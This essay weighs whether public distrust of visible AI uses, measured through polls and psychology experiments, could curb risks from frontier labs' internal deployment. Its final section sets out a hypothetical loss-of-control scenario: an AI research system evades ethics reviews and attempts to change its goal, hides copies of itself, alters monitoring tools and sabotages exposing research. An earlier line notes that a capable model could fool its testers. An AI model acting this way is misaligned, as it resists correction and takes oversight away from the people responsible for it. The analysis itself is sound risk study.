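AI researchers call the gap between what systems can do and what people use them for an *overhang*. In December 2025, Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, described a "cyber capability overhang" in the newsletter *Import AI 438* (Clark, 2025). Clark also predicted that by the summer of 2026 parts of the digital world would be changing extremely fast, but that it would feel "somewhat ghostly" even to people at the centre of it.

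Narayanan agrees that there is a large gap between possible and actual use of AI, and accepts that current models could perform most economically valuable tasks over a couple of decades. Narayanan finds this gap mostly reassuring because it means a new model can't upend the economy overnight, but to someone worried about catastrophe, it means that a great deal of ability is available to the first person willing to misuse it. The comparison with electricity fails here because generators posed no similar danger before they were sold.

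Kapoor and Narayanan concede part of this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They write that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process by which organisations adopt technology. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their account of slow economic change in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. *AI is not normal technology*, an online reply to Kapoor and Narayanan's original essay, objects more broadly that impacts that are gradual at first need not stay gradual.

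If developers use that spare ability to speed up their own AI research, slow adoption elsewhere may give institutions less time than they expect. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote to their 2025 guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

Their answer to the build-up is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They think governments could delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most, since rivals catch up and other developers publish models that anyone can download. They would use the time to find security flaws, screen orders for synthetic DNA and protect badly defended places such as schools, hospitals and power grids. In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan) still called resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

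Slow adoption improves safety only if institutions do this work while they wait, and some of the work requires AI. A hospital could use a model to search its own network for weaknesses before an attacker does. If patients' distrust makes the hospital's managers wary of AI in general, they may reject that model along with one that reads scans.

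## The case that everyday distrust leads to limits on frontier developers

Suppose a father learns that his daughter's school marks essays with AI. He complains without success, and at the next election he votes for a candidate who promises to restrict AI companies. If enough voters do the same, the resulting laws may restrict a frontier developer's research agents, which the father has never heard of. On this view, the total pressure on the industry matters more than which uses of AI provoked it.

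*A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023) made a version of this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. It predicted that people hurt, betrayed or put out of work by AI could join those who feared extinction in a global movement that made AI research shameful. This stigma, it argued, would make AGI much less likely to arrive by 2043.

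The argument depends on many people caring about AI. When few voters care about an issue, lobbies and officials largely decide it, according to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach and colleagues, 2025). Warnings of extinction have not drawn large crowds. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a July 2026 post by a technology entrepreneur, notes that about 300 people came to the biggest protest by PauseAI, which campaigns against extinction risk. At around the same time, over 1,800 people signed a petition that stopped a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. Signing a petition takes less effort than marching through London, but the town also has far fewer people than London.

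### Anger at the same companies

Distrust might carry over because some of the companies people already dislike also train frontier models. Alex McCoy, who then led the left wing of the campaign group Humans First, said in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that job losses, surveillance and data centres are "symptoms" of a group of billionaires whom nobody holds to account. If voters come to agree, a law that sends inspectors into a developer's offices would address their complaint, even though none of them had asked for it.

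Aziz Huq makes a similar argument in Jacobin's *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (2026). Huq traces several of the public's fears to one business strategy of building AI at enormous scale on borrowed money, but thinks voters see the connection only weakly, so someone would have to explain it to them.

Public hostility could also affect companies before any law passes. *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* suggests that employees are more willing to expose wrongdoing when they expect the public to welcome it. This matters especially for internal deployment, since employees are among the few people who know about it. Companies may also make promises to improve their image, and activists and investors can then hold them to those promises. ExxonMobil published reports on climate risk in 2018 under pressure from investors, after resisting for years. According to the post,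 though, AI companies might respond with public relations instead of safety work, or become more secretive.

People who are angry about AI may also blame someone other than the frontier developers. A patient harmed by Epic's sepsis tool has no obvious reason to blame Anthropic. Some people distrust AI because they think it is useless, and a commenter on the post pointed out that many of them regard talk of superintelligence as advertising. Such people might vote against a data centre without seeing any need for safety tests.

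### One coalition from many grievances

John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, imagines a family in Ohio. The father worries about AI at his office and about a data centre behind the local school. His teenager spends hours on ChatGPT, and his daughter at college wants to drop out and work in construction. Sherman's main concern is human extinction, but he wants campaigners to recruit this whole family.

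People with different worries about AI can form a coalition around a single demand. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* gives the example of Sanders's proposal to halt data centre construction until Congress passes a broad AI law. People living near the sites would get a reprieve, while unions, parents and people who fear extinction would gain leverage over the eventual law. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA set a small precedent when it endorsed California's SB 1047.

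But Understanding AI doubts that the coalition will hold. Some critics of AI think the companies exaggerate its progress, while people who fear extinction are worried because progress is so fast. The technology journalist Brian Merchant said that Sanders's remarks about human survival had alienated some people on the labour left. Residents who defeat a data centre may also stop campaigning.

Humans First tried to build such a coalition. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with extinction risk, incubated the group and lent it money. Humans First launched in March 2026 with a left wing and a right wing, but became purely conservative within about a month. Its new chair was Amy Kremer, a Trump ally who had helped organise the January 6 rally in 2021. Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that left and right operate too differently to work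 in one group. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* suggests that attacks from people close to Trump, who called the group a front for wealthy donors, also contributed significantly to the change.

Kremer's story fits spillover well. She said she got involved because of reports about chatbots manipulating children and helping adults commit crimes. In May, her group, Humans First, published a letter asking Trump to have the most powerful models examined and approved before release. This rule would have the weakness Toner identified, since a developer's staff could still use a model before its release. The group then turned to data centres. At a protest it co-hosted in New Jersey that summer, the protesters Transformer spoke to seemed to know little about the group beyond its name. There was little sign that they connected everyday harms to frontier models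 as its leaders had.

### When everyday harms crowd out catastrophic ones

*Crowding out* is the opposite of spillover. It occurs when attention to everyday harms reduces action on catastrophic ones.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects this to happen to any popular movement for AI safety. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues that such a movement would have to recruit people through worries about jobs, inequality and the environment, and that these worries would come to dominate its agenda. Leicht also argues that a movement needs a fixed demand, but useful safety policies change as AI does. Campaigners who had united around a pause at the level of GPT-4, a 2023 model, would now be asking for something unworkable.

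They would also struggle to tell whether they were succeeding. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and use the counts to decide when to switch from seat belts to car design, but nobody can observe whether the risk of extinction is falling. Leicht warns that a movement might even celebrate when a company stops releasing its most advanced models and keeps them for internal use. For someone who accepts the mismatch claim, this would be close to the worst result, because public pressure would have hidden the models from outsiders.

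Leicht does take public feeling seriously, though. Unorganised support for regulation helped persuade 99 senators to reject a proposed freeze on state AI laws in 2025. Leicht fears that organising this support would make it look manufactured, a charge critics later made against Humans First. So Leicht objects mainly to building a movement, and spillover could happen without one.

People who worry about present harms have often made the reverse complaint, that talk of extinction distracts from those harms. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replied by asking why people shouldn't care about both, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) added that rules on current harms may also reduce existential risk. But it is easier for a voter to care about both than for a legislature to act on both, because a legislature has limited time. A bill on children's chatbots could take up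 weeks that a committee might have spent on frontier developers.

### From small laws to larger ones

A narrow law can be widened later. A coroner found that online content had contributed to the death of Molly Russell, a British schoolgirl. Public anger centred on children and social media, but the Online Safety Act that followed was much broader. Ministers can add offences to it, and the regulator, Ofcom, can extend its codes of practice without a new Act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also describes a California privacy law that legislators rushed through to head off a stricter ballot measure. Voters widened it within two years, and about twenty states have since followed California's example.

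The entrepreneur who wrote the post expects the systems for handling everyday harms, such as testing and incident reporting, to overlap with what frontier developers need, but calls this the least proven claim in the argument. Both examples grew within their own field. The Online Safety Act covers services that the public uses, so Ofcom would need new powers to inspect a model that only a company's staff can use.

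One supporter of an international ban on superintelligence welcomes, with reservations, the weak rules that might pass in the meantime. Published tests and whistleblower protections could reveal frightening behaviour and prompt governments to act. But safety tests have only a small chance of catching the worst dangers, since a model clever enough to kill everyone could probably fool its testers.

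This supporter is unsure whether weak laws lead to strong ones. Strong laws followed weak ones in some cases but not others, and where they did, a change in public attitudes may have caused both. Psychologists have tested a related idea, that people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one. In 1983 Beaman and colleagues reviewed these experiments and found mixed results, some of them in the opposite direction. Experiments on individuals are also weak evidence about legislatures.

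Weak laws could instead tire legislators, who may ask why they need more rules when they have just passed some. Campaigning for weak laws also takes time from campaigning for strong ones. The supporter thinks campaigning for strong laws is probably the better use of that time, but calls the arguments for this far from definitive.

### Can ordinary rules stifle a whole field?

An accumulation of small rules might slow AI without anyone banning it. AI Impacts argues that this happened to nuclear power, without a police state or world government. Rules in one country can hold back an industry everywhere because most of its innovation happens in a few clusters. A cluster that regulation destroys usually doesn't reappear abroad, because other countries find it easier to copy an existing technology than to invent the next one.

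AI Impacts gives other examples of limits on technology. Opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even research on geoengineering, and regulators have almost ended trials that deliberately infect vaccine volunteers. AI may be easier to restrain in one respect, because only a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the chip supply chain. But AI researchers can work remotely and copy their software anywhere. AI Impacts also accepts that most technologies never face such limits, and that successful bans took a concerted effort.

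The nuclear example is less clear than it looks. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) covers five decades of American construction costs, which were already rising before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around a reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Interference with construction by inspectors and other safety staff accounted for about 30% of that increase. The rest came mostly from design changes and from falling productivity, which was partly due to workers lacking tools and materials.

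The 30% probably understates the effect of regulation, since some of the design changes also served safety, and the building's direct costs are a small part of a plant's total cost. Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* mainly blames regulation. But regulation didn't stop the industry everywhere. China, Japan and South Korea have built plants faster than the global median since 1990, and even in the United States, Westinghouse developed a new reactor that relies on natural forces for emergency cooling.

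Nuclear rules also applied to an industry whose costs were already rising, whereas AI of a given ability tends to get cheaper. And they restricted what opponents of nuclear power wanted restricted, by making reactors harder to build. For spillover to work, anger about essay marking has to lead to limits on research agents, and the history of nuclear power is no evidence that anger about one use of a technology can bring about limits on another.

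### Rules that strengthen the largest companies

Even if public anger produces strict laws, frontier developers may gain from them. In one story in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a small group asks a regulator for computing power to study how models work inside. The regulator refuses, but approves huge projects by large companies, because officials wrote the rules with such companies in mind. In another story, a licensing law outlaws the useful models that anyone can download. Customers then have to buy from the biggest companies, whose profits double.

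These are invented, but companies do have a motive to seek such laws. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public* accuses large AI companies of calling AI dangerous in order to block free competitors. A regulator might find three developers easier to supervise than three hundred, though the three would have more money for lobbying.

### Telling spillover from crowding out

Spillover and crowding out can happen at the same time, in different people or legislatures. If support for child safety laws and frontier rules rose together, that would be weak evidence that one led to the other, because a single event, such as the July hack, could have raised both. Comparing similar people or places, only some of which had a dispute over everyday AI, would be more useful.

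| Whom to watch | Would favour spillover | Would favour crowding out |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who fought a data centre | They back frontier limits more than people in similar towns do | They lose interest in AI once the project is dead |
| Legislators who passed a law on chatbots or hiring | They take up frontier rules sooner than legislators elsewhere | They treat AI as dealt with, or trade away frontier rules to save the law |
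| Regulators set up for everyday harms | They gain powers over internal deployment and use them | They deal only with consumer products |
| Frontier developers | They accept outside inspection to calm the public | They gain customers from smaller rivals, or keep more models internal |

Jacobin reports that voters rejected new data centre construction in 46 of 47 local referenda in November 2026, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. These votes are not enough to show spillover, because some of the voters may have objected only to the noise.

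## Which uses of AI people distrust, and why

The visibility of an AI system does not determine whether people distrust it. People object to driverless taxis, but their views of software that works out of sight vary widely. Most Americans accept AI that searches for benefits fraud and dislike AI that screens loan applications, though the people affected would rarely notice either program.

### Surveys of particular uses

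In the summer of 2026, researchers led by Rutgers University asked Americans about five kinds of decision: hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, wanted no AI involved at all. The 5,154 adults surveyed came from a market-research company's online sample. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population, but the sample was not random, so the exact figures may be somewhat off.

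For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Quinnipiac University polled 1,562 adults that April by calling random telephone numbers. Only 23% were comfortable with AI screening health insurance claims, 27% with AI screening loan applications and 30% with AI screening job applications. But 53% were comfortable with AI helping the police identify suspects, for example by facial recognition, and 42% were not.

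In June 2025, Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults how large a role AI should play in various tasks (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*). Most would give it at least a small role in forecasting the weather (74%), detecting financial crime (70%), detecting benefits fraud (70%), developing drugs (66%) and identifying crime suspects (61%), compared with 46% for mental health support. About two-thirds wanted AI to play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love, and 73% wanted it to play no role in advising people about their faith in God.

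These answers can't be combined into a single ranking, because "at least a small role" is a much lower bar than "comfortable". Someone who would let a program flag a few odd-looking forms for an official to check could say yes to Pew and no to Quinnipiac. No more than about a third of Pew's respondents wanted AI to play a big role in any one task.

### Driverless cars

Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. adults say they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car* reports that in February 2026, 71% of US adults said they would be not too or not at all comfortable riding in one. Another 16% said they would be somewhat comfortable, and 7% very or extremely comfortable.

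AAA, the American motoring organisation, asks US drivers every year whether they would trust a self-driving vehicle. In early 2025, 13% said they would, up from 9% a year before, and six in ten were afraid to ride in one (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*). The share who would trust one had been 15% in 2022, according to the car-pricing company Kelley Blue Book. AAA questioned 888 people, with a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points, so some of these changes could be due to chance.

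Britons seem at least as wary. YouGov polled 1,000 British adults and found that 79% had little or no trust in driverless taxis. If price and convenience were the same, 85% would take a taxi with a human driver. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most uneasy of the eight nationalities. Yet Greater London Authority polling from June 2026 found that only 42% of Londoners opposed bringing driverless passenger vehicles to the city, while 29% supported it. Londoners may differ from other Britons, but people can also refuse to ride in driverless vehicles without wanting to stop others from riding in them.

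Driverless cars are among the most visible uses of AI, so these polls fit the mismatch claim. But seeing the cars does not seem to cause the distrust. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) shows how few respondents were judging from experience. Robotaxis are a regular sight in San Francisco, and *Autonomous vehicles* (2025), by the market-research firm GWI, found that 30% of Californians were very or extremely comfortable with riding in a driverless car, against 17% of Americans generally. Californians may have liked new technology more to begin with, though, which would also help explain why companies launched there.

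Trains are another reason to doubt that visibility causes the distrust. The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) covers licensed drivers who knew at least a little about automation. Over those six years, they became more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways but less comfortable with robotaxis and fully automated private cars. Passengers can see that there is no driver as easily on a train as in a taxi. But a train runs on rails, while a taxi has to deal with cyclists, roadworks and children in the road. The most common concern people gave the Greater London Authority was how the vehicles would respond to unexpected situations.

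### Visibility and its rivals

The table compares some of these uses. The second and third columns are rough judgements, since a job applicant may occasionally learn that software rejected them. The figures for a "role" come from Pew's 2025 survey, those for screening from Quinnipiac, and the one for driverless cars from Pew's 2026 survey.

| Use | Do the people affected notice the AI? | Does it judge a particular person? | Share of US adults in favour |
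|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | Rarely | No | 74% (at least a small role) |
| Searching for benefits fraud | Rarely | Yes | 70% (at least a small role) |
| Identifying crime suspects | Rarely | Yes | 61% (at least a small role) |
| Screening job applications | Sometimes | Yes | 30% (comfortable) |
| Screening loan applications | Rarely | Yes | 27% (comfortable) |
| Screening health insurance claims | Rarely | Yes | 23% (comfortable) |
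| Driving a car | Yes | No | 23% (at least somewhat comfortable) |

The visibility of these uses is a poor predictor of their popularity. Insurance screening is one of the least visible, and it ties with driverless cars as the least popular.

People may distrust AI more when it judges individuals. This explanation works better for hiring, loans and insurance, but it doesn't fit fraud detection and policing, where AI also judges individuals. A false facial recognition match could put an innocent person in jail, which is worse than being refused a loan. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, suggested that people may accept AI in policing because they see it as protecting society. If she is right, most respondents picture themselves as applicants when asked about loans, but as potential crime victims when asked about suspects.

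Differences by income are consistent with this. In Quinnipiac's 2025 poll, 59% of people with household incomes below $50,000 thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 60% of those with incomes above $200,000 thought it would do more good than harm. A richer person has less reason to fear a program that rejects loan applications, and may profit from it as a shareholder in the bank. But income is also correlated with education, office work and how often people use AI, so the gap could have other causes.

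Surveys also have a limitation that matters a great deal for the mismatch claim, because asking people about AI in loan screening tells them that banks might use it. Outside the survey, the same people may apply for a mortgage without thinking about AI. So people can dislike a hidden use when they're told about it but do nothing about it in practice. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told Wiblin in a 2025 interview that people don't always know when they might be interacting with AI. Only 27% of US adults thought they interacted with AI at least several times a day, while nearly 80% of the AI experts Pew surveyed thought Americans did.

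The premise that people mainly distrust visible uses of AI therefore describes their attitudes poorly, though it is a better description of the distrust they act on.

### Who has the final say

Whether a person makes the final decision explains some of the pattern that visibility does not. In the Rutgers survey, 34% would let AI assist with hiring if it did not make the final decision, several times the share who would let it decide alone. For parole, 26% would let it assist. The wording of other polls may have influenced answers in a similar way. Quinnipiac asked about AI that would "assist police", which implies that an officer decides, but about AI that would "screen" loans, which might mean that no person reads the application.

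But about half of the Rutgers respondents rejected AI in these decisions even as an assistant. They may have doubted that the human would still make the decision. For example, a manager who has 400 applications ranked by a computer may never open the one ranked 390th.

People accept supervised AI more readily in medicine, as the Gallup poll on diagnosis and treatment showed. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,397 adults that March. Even if an AI tool were proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human, 81% would want to rely on both, 14% on a human alone and 3% on AI alone.

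Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took this as a sign of how little people trust AI. That is plausible for the 14%, who would choose the less accurate reader and so fit the definition of algorithm aversion. The 81% are harder to classify, because wanting both could be sensible. The question stipulated that AI was better than a human, not that it was better than the two together, and a radiologist might catch a tumour that the program missed.

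Polls on medical AI seem to disagree largely because they ask about different things. In 2025, Quinnipiac asked about "medical advances", and 59% expected AI to do more good than harm. In 2026 it asked about "health care", and only 43% expected more good, while 45% expected more harm. Opinion may have become more negative, as it did on AI in education, which Quinnipiac asked about in both years. But "medical advances" suggests new cures, while "health care" may also remind people of insurers and hospital bills. People can consistently want AI to help develop drugs, want a doctor involved when it reads scans, and want it kept out of decisions about who gets a kidney first.

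Military AI is a useful comparison because few civilians encounter it. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, in January 2026. They asked about six military uses that differed in whether the AI helped to kill and how much it did without a human. Support fell as automation increased and was consistently lower for lethal uses. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country.

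Objecting in principle to killing by machine mattered mainly for that one use. Across all six uses, the best predictor of support was whether a person thought AI was beneficial in general. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that people who know little about military AI judge it by the AI they meet in everyday life. If so, distrust can extend to uses people have never seen, though a survey taken at one time cannot establish which opinion came first. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of military uses. Some may have thought that because the technology was dangerous, their own country needed to have it.

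### What experiments add

Pollsters ask people what they think about AI in general. Psychologists have run experiments in which people choose between an algorithm and a human, or judge advice from one or the other.

A 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey popularized the term "algorithm aversion". Participants forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, based on their applications. Some saw how a statistical model performed before choosing whether to bet on it or on a human forecaster. The model was more accurate, but people who had seen its mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen the human do worse, and they seemed to forgive human errors more easily.

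In a 2019 study by Logg, Minson and Moore, participants estimated a quantity, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and could revise their estimate after receiving advice. Everyone received the same advice, but people moved further towards it when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This held even for predicting romantic attraction, where most respondents to a later Pew survey said AI should have no role. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced national security forecasters also gave the algorithm less weight, which made their estimates less accurate.

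The two results are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants generally had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Trust also depends on the type of task. In another 2019 paper, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found that people trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, such as recommending a date, than for tasks that seemed objective, such as analysing data. Describing a task as measurable made people more willing to use an algorithm for it.

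In the same year, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge studied attitudes to automated medical care. People were less willing to use an automated provider than a human one, even when both were equally accurate. The researchers traced this to a belief that a machine would overlook what was unusual about them. People were less resistant when the AI tailored its care to the individual, or when it advised a doctor who made the decision. The favourable answers in the Gallup poll fit this result.

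*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), published in *Psychological Bulletin*, combined 163 studies, including those four papers, with 82,078 participants in total. It proposes that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human at the task and see no need to take account of the individual. Otherwise, they prefer the human. MIT Sloan gives predicting a product's sales as an example of a task that meets both conditions.

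The results fit this proposal on average. People preferred AI where both conditions held, with an effect size of 0.27, and preferred humans otherwise, with an effect size of 0.50. These effect sizes are the difference between two average responses, divided by how much individual responses vary (the standard deviation). If responses follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.50 means that about 69% of people judging a human gave a better rating than the average person judging an AI, compared with 50% if there were no preference. For the 0.27 effect in favour of AI, the corresponding figure is about 61%. Both preferences are therefore moderate or small, and many individuals go against them.

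The results of the combined studies also vary widely. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* uses a slightly different cut-off for favourable tasks, for which it reports an average effect of 0.20 in favour of AI. But 80% of similar studies should find effects between 0.26 in favour of humans and 0.66 in favour of AI, so a new experiment on a task that seems ideal for AI could easily find that people prefer a human.

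In most cases, the researchers could not ask the original participants how capable they thought the AI was, so coders rated each task instead. The supplement also tests the simpler idea that people prefer AI for analytical tasks. When the researchers replaced capability with how analytical the task was, they could not predict when people would prefer AI. This counts against a crude reading of Castelo and colleagues' result, that people prefer AI for any task involving logic or data.

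Participants preferred AI more strongly when it was a physical robot than when it was an algorithm without a body. This is direct evidence against the idea that being visible makes AI unpopular, because a robot carrying towels down a hotel corridor is much easier to notice than a program that sets the price of the room.

The most recent articles in the analysis date from 2022, so participants were not judging anything like current AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from two decades of consumer experiments and found an average effect of 0.21 against AI, less than half the size of the aversion above. They also argue that this resistance is changing fast, depends strongly on context and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

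The two-condition theory helps explain several puzzling poll results. Searching for benefits fraud means comparing millions of records, which people expect a computer to do well, and few taxpayers want the search to consider a claimant's personality. Job applicants, however, want someone to consider their personality. Passengers don't need a driver to understand them personally, so the theory implies that people distrust driverless cars because they doubt that AI can drive.

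If so, distrust of driverless cars should fade as people come to think better of AI's abilities, while distrust of hiring software should persist. Polls show early signs of this. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of respondents who thought AI was worse than people fell between 2023 and 2026 by seven percentage points for driving and five for medical advice, but barely changed for hiring recommendations. Enthusiasm for driverless cars also grew, from 25% of US adult citizens in YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025) to 32% in YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), eight months later. These changes are modest, and Gallup's respondents still rated AI as worse than people at driving.

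### Dread and the unknown

An older theory explains the fear of driverless cars without reference to AI's abilities. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic summarised surveys in which people rated hazards ranging from bicycles to nuclear power. Two groups of qualities accounted for much of the difference in how people rated the hazards. People *dreaded* those that seemed uncontrollable, deadly, potentially catastrophic or unfair in whom they harmed. They regarded a risk as *unknown* if it seemed new, poorly understood, impossible to observe or slow to cause harm. Nuclear power scored high on both dread and the unknown.

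Dread mattered most for politics, because the more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Expert ratings, by contrast, mostly followed the number of deaths a hazard caused each year. This is one reason a driverless car can frighten people despite a good safety record. The passenger can't take the wheel, a crash might be fatal, and the technology is new. Someone who drives home tired may take a greater risk but feels in control.

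In Pew's 2025 survey, about six in ten Americans also wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. Yam contrasted this with the early internet. In 1999, 62% of people told Pew they liked having access to so much information. Yam said people chose to go online and knew when they were doing it.

In Slovic's surveys, hazards that people could not observe tended to seem riskier. Radiation, for example, is frightening partly because it is invisible. This challenges an assumption common among defenders of the mismatch claim, that hidden uses of AI escape distrust because people cannot see them. But people have to know that a hazard exists to fear it.

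The two theories lead to different predictions about AI research automation, one of the uses most central to the mismatch claim. People may well believe that AI is good at writing and testing code, and this work requires no sympathy for anyone's personal circumstances, so the theory in *AI aversion or appreciation?* would predict approval. But AI that helps to build its own successors is also new, hard to observe and possibly uncontrollable, so Slovic's theory would predict dread. People's reactions may depend on how a pollster describes the technology, since the same agent could be called "software that helps engineers find bugs" or "AI that designs more powerful AI".

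Pollsters have mostly asked about decisions that respondents can imagine being made about them. Polls about superintelligence or the pace of AI come closer to frontier research, but someone can think AI is moving too fast without having a view on what a company's AI agents do overnight.

### The failures people recognise

Even with a familiar product, people notice some dangers much more readily than others. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues surveyed 960 people in the United States about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. They wrote 24 short scenarios about a fictional tool called Waso, covering 12 types of failure, and had eight experts check which failure each one illustrated. In one, someone cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks for a safe recipe, and Waso suggests one that contains nuts. In another,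 someone wants fun places to visit nearby, and Waso gives an address along with a real person's name, email address and phone number.

Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in the chatbot's output, such as made-up facts, but often unaware of failures that began with how a company had designed or released the product, such as problematic data collection. A person may recognise that the chatbot should not have shown a stranger's phone number, but not ask how the company got it.

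This is better evidence than any of the polls that visibility matters. It also shows that a single product can have both visible and hidden parts. People can see a chatbot but not the training behind it, so they can distrust the right product and still miss the most important thing wrong with it. Li and colleagues note that someone can be good at using these tools and still not know about harmful ways companies develop them.

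The study is less informative about catastrophic risk. Its scenarios came from publicly reported incidents, mostly involving an ordinary person and a chatbot. Someone who overlooks a data collection problem might still be alarmed that a model had escaped a test environment. The participants may also know more about software than the average American, since they came from Prolific, a website for online studies.

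### Using AI without trusting it

People's use of AI has grown quickly, but their opinion of it has stayed low or got worse. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on 5,119 adults, found that 49% used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, when Pew worded the question slightly differently. A fifth of adults used them for medical advice. Yet 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one.

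Quinnipiac also found that use of AI rose while trust did not. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. The share who thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time went from 22% to 21%. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%.

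In the Rutgers surveys, the share of people who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026. Overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at about 46%, while the share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. Frequent use did little to reassure people, as 48% of daily users were worried, compared with half of all adults. It also didn't seem to teach them much about AI, since daily users judged 49% of statements about it correctly, compared with an average of 48% for everyone.

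Using AI while distrusting it is not always contradictory. A person can ask a chatbot for a birthday poem without trusting it on medicine, or use it to find sources and then read them. But many people rely on it for more than that. In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), Kyle Dropp, president of the polling company Morning Consult, said of a May 2026 survey of 1,501 adults that Americans were using AI for health, money and legal decisions although "trust hasn’t caught up to usage".

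Others have little choice about using AI. Nearly a third of employed people in the Rutgers survey said their job required it. An accountant whose firm has switched to an AI tool may dislike it and still count as a user in adoption figures.

Chatbot use is hard to reconcile with the premise that distrusting a use of AI slows its adoption. Chatbots are highly visible and most people doubt their answers, yet about half of American adults use them. These surveys cannot rule out that more trust would have made adoption even faster. But a user can ignore a bad answer or close the window, so people who distrust chatbots can easily keep using them.

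Employers and lenders, not applicants, choose hiring and loan software. Applicants may distrust it far more than they distrust ChatGPT, but a person who needs a job will usually apply anyway. Driverless taxis are much easier to refuse where taxis with drivers are still available, and a passenger who distrusts one can't use it half-heartedly, as people do with chatbots. But the 85% of Britons who preferred a human driver were assuming the same price and convenience, and some might change their minds if the driverless taxi cost half as much.

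## Where catastrophic risk arises

A driverless taxi can kill its passengers, but it is hard to see how one could kill millions of people. That is not enough to establish the mismatch claim's third premise, which is that catastrophic risk lies mainly in uses outsiders seldom notice. The usual argument for this premise starts with what happens inside the companies that build the most capable models.

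### Why companies use their best systems first

Stix and colleagues give two reasons why frontier developers would keep their best systems to themselves, at least for a while. First, AI researchers are their scarcest and most valuable workers. A company whose AI could do that job might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, which could be worth far more than selling access to the model. Second, the first company to build AGI may take most of the market, and an early release would help its rivals catch up.

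In April 2025 there was little evidence that AI companies were hoarding their models. OpenAI had used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and had kept a speech system called Voice Engine unreleased for over a year. But OpenAI used the Voice Engine delay partly for safety research, so a long delay doesn't show that a company is hoarding. Stix and colleagues also acknowledged that companies were releasing models rapidly, though they thought this could quickly change.

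An AI system may be more dangerous when used inside the company that built it than when sold to customers. Customers usually get a model trained to refuse harmful requests, with filters around it. Staff may use a version without these restrictions, and may let it work on the company's code, its computing clusters and the training of its successor. When Stix and colleagues wrote, there was no public evidence of what access companies gave their internal systems.

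### Losing control of an AI researcher

In their loss-of-control scenario, a company tells an AI system to improve the company's AI research. The system does well, perhaps cutting the cost of training to a third, so the staff give it harder work and more computing power. Then an ethics review delays an experiment, or somebody tries to change the system's goal. The system finds a way around these obstacles, and because its results are good, training rewards the evasion. Over time it becomes more inclined to gather resources and avoid oversight.

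By now the AI also helps write the company's software. It could hide copies of itself, alter the monitoring tools or sabotage research that might expose it. When the staff notice, copies may already be running throughout the company and its partners, and nobody may be able to shut them all down.

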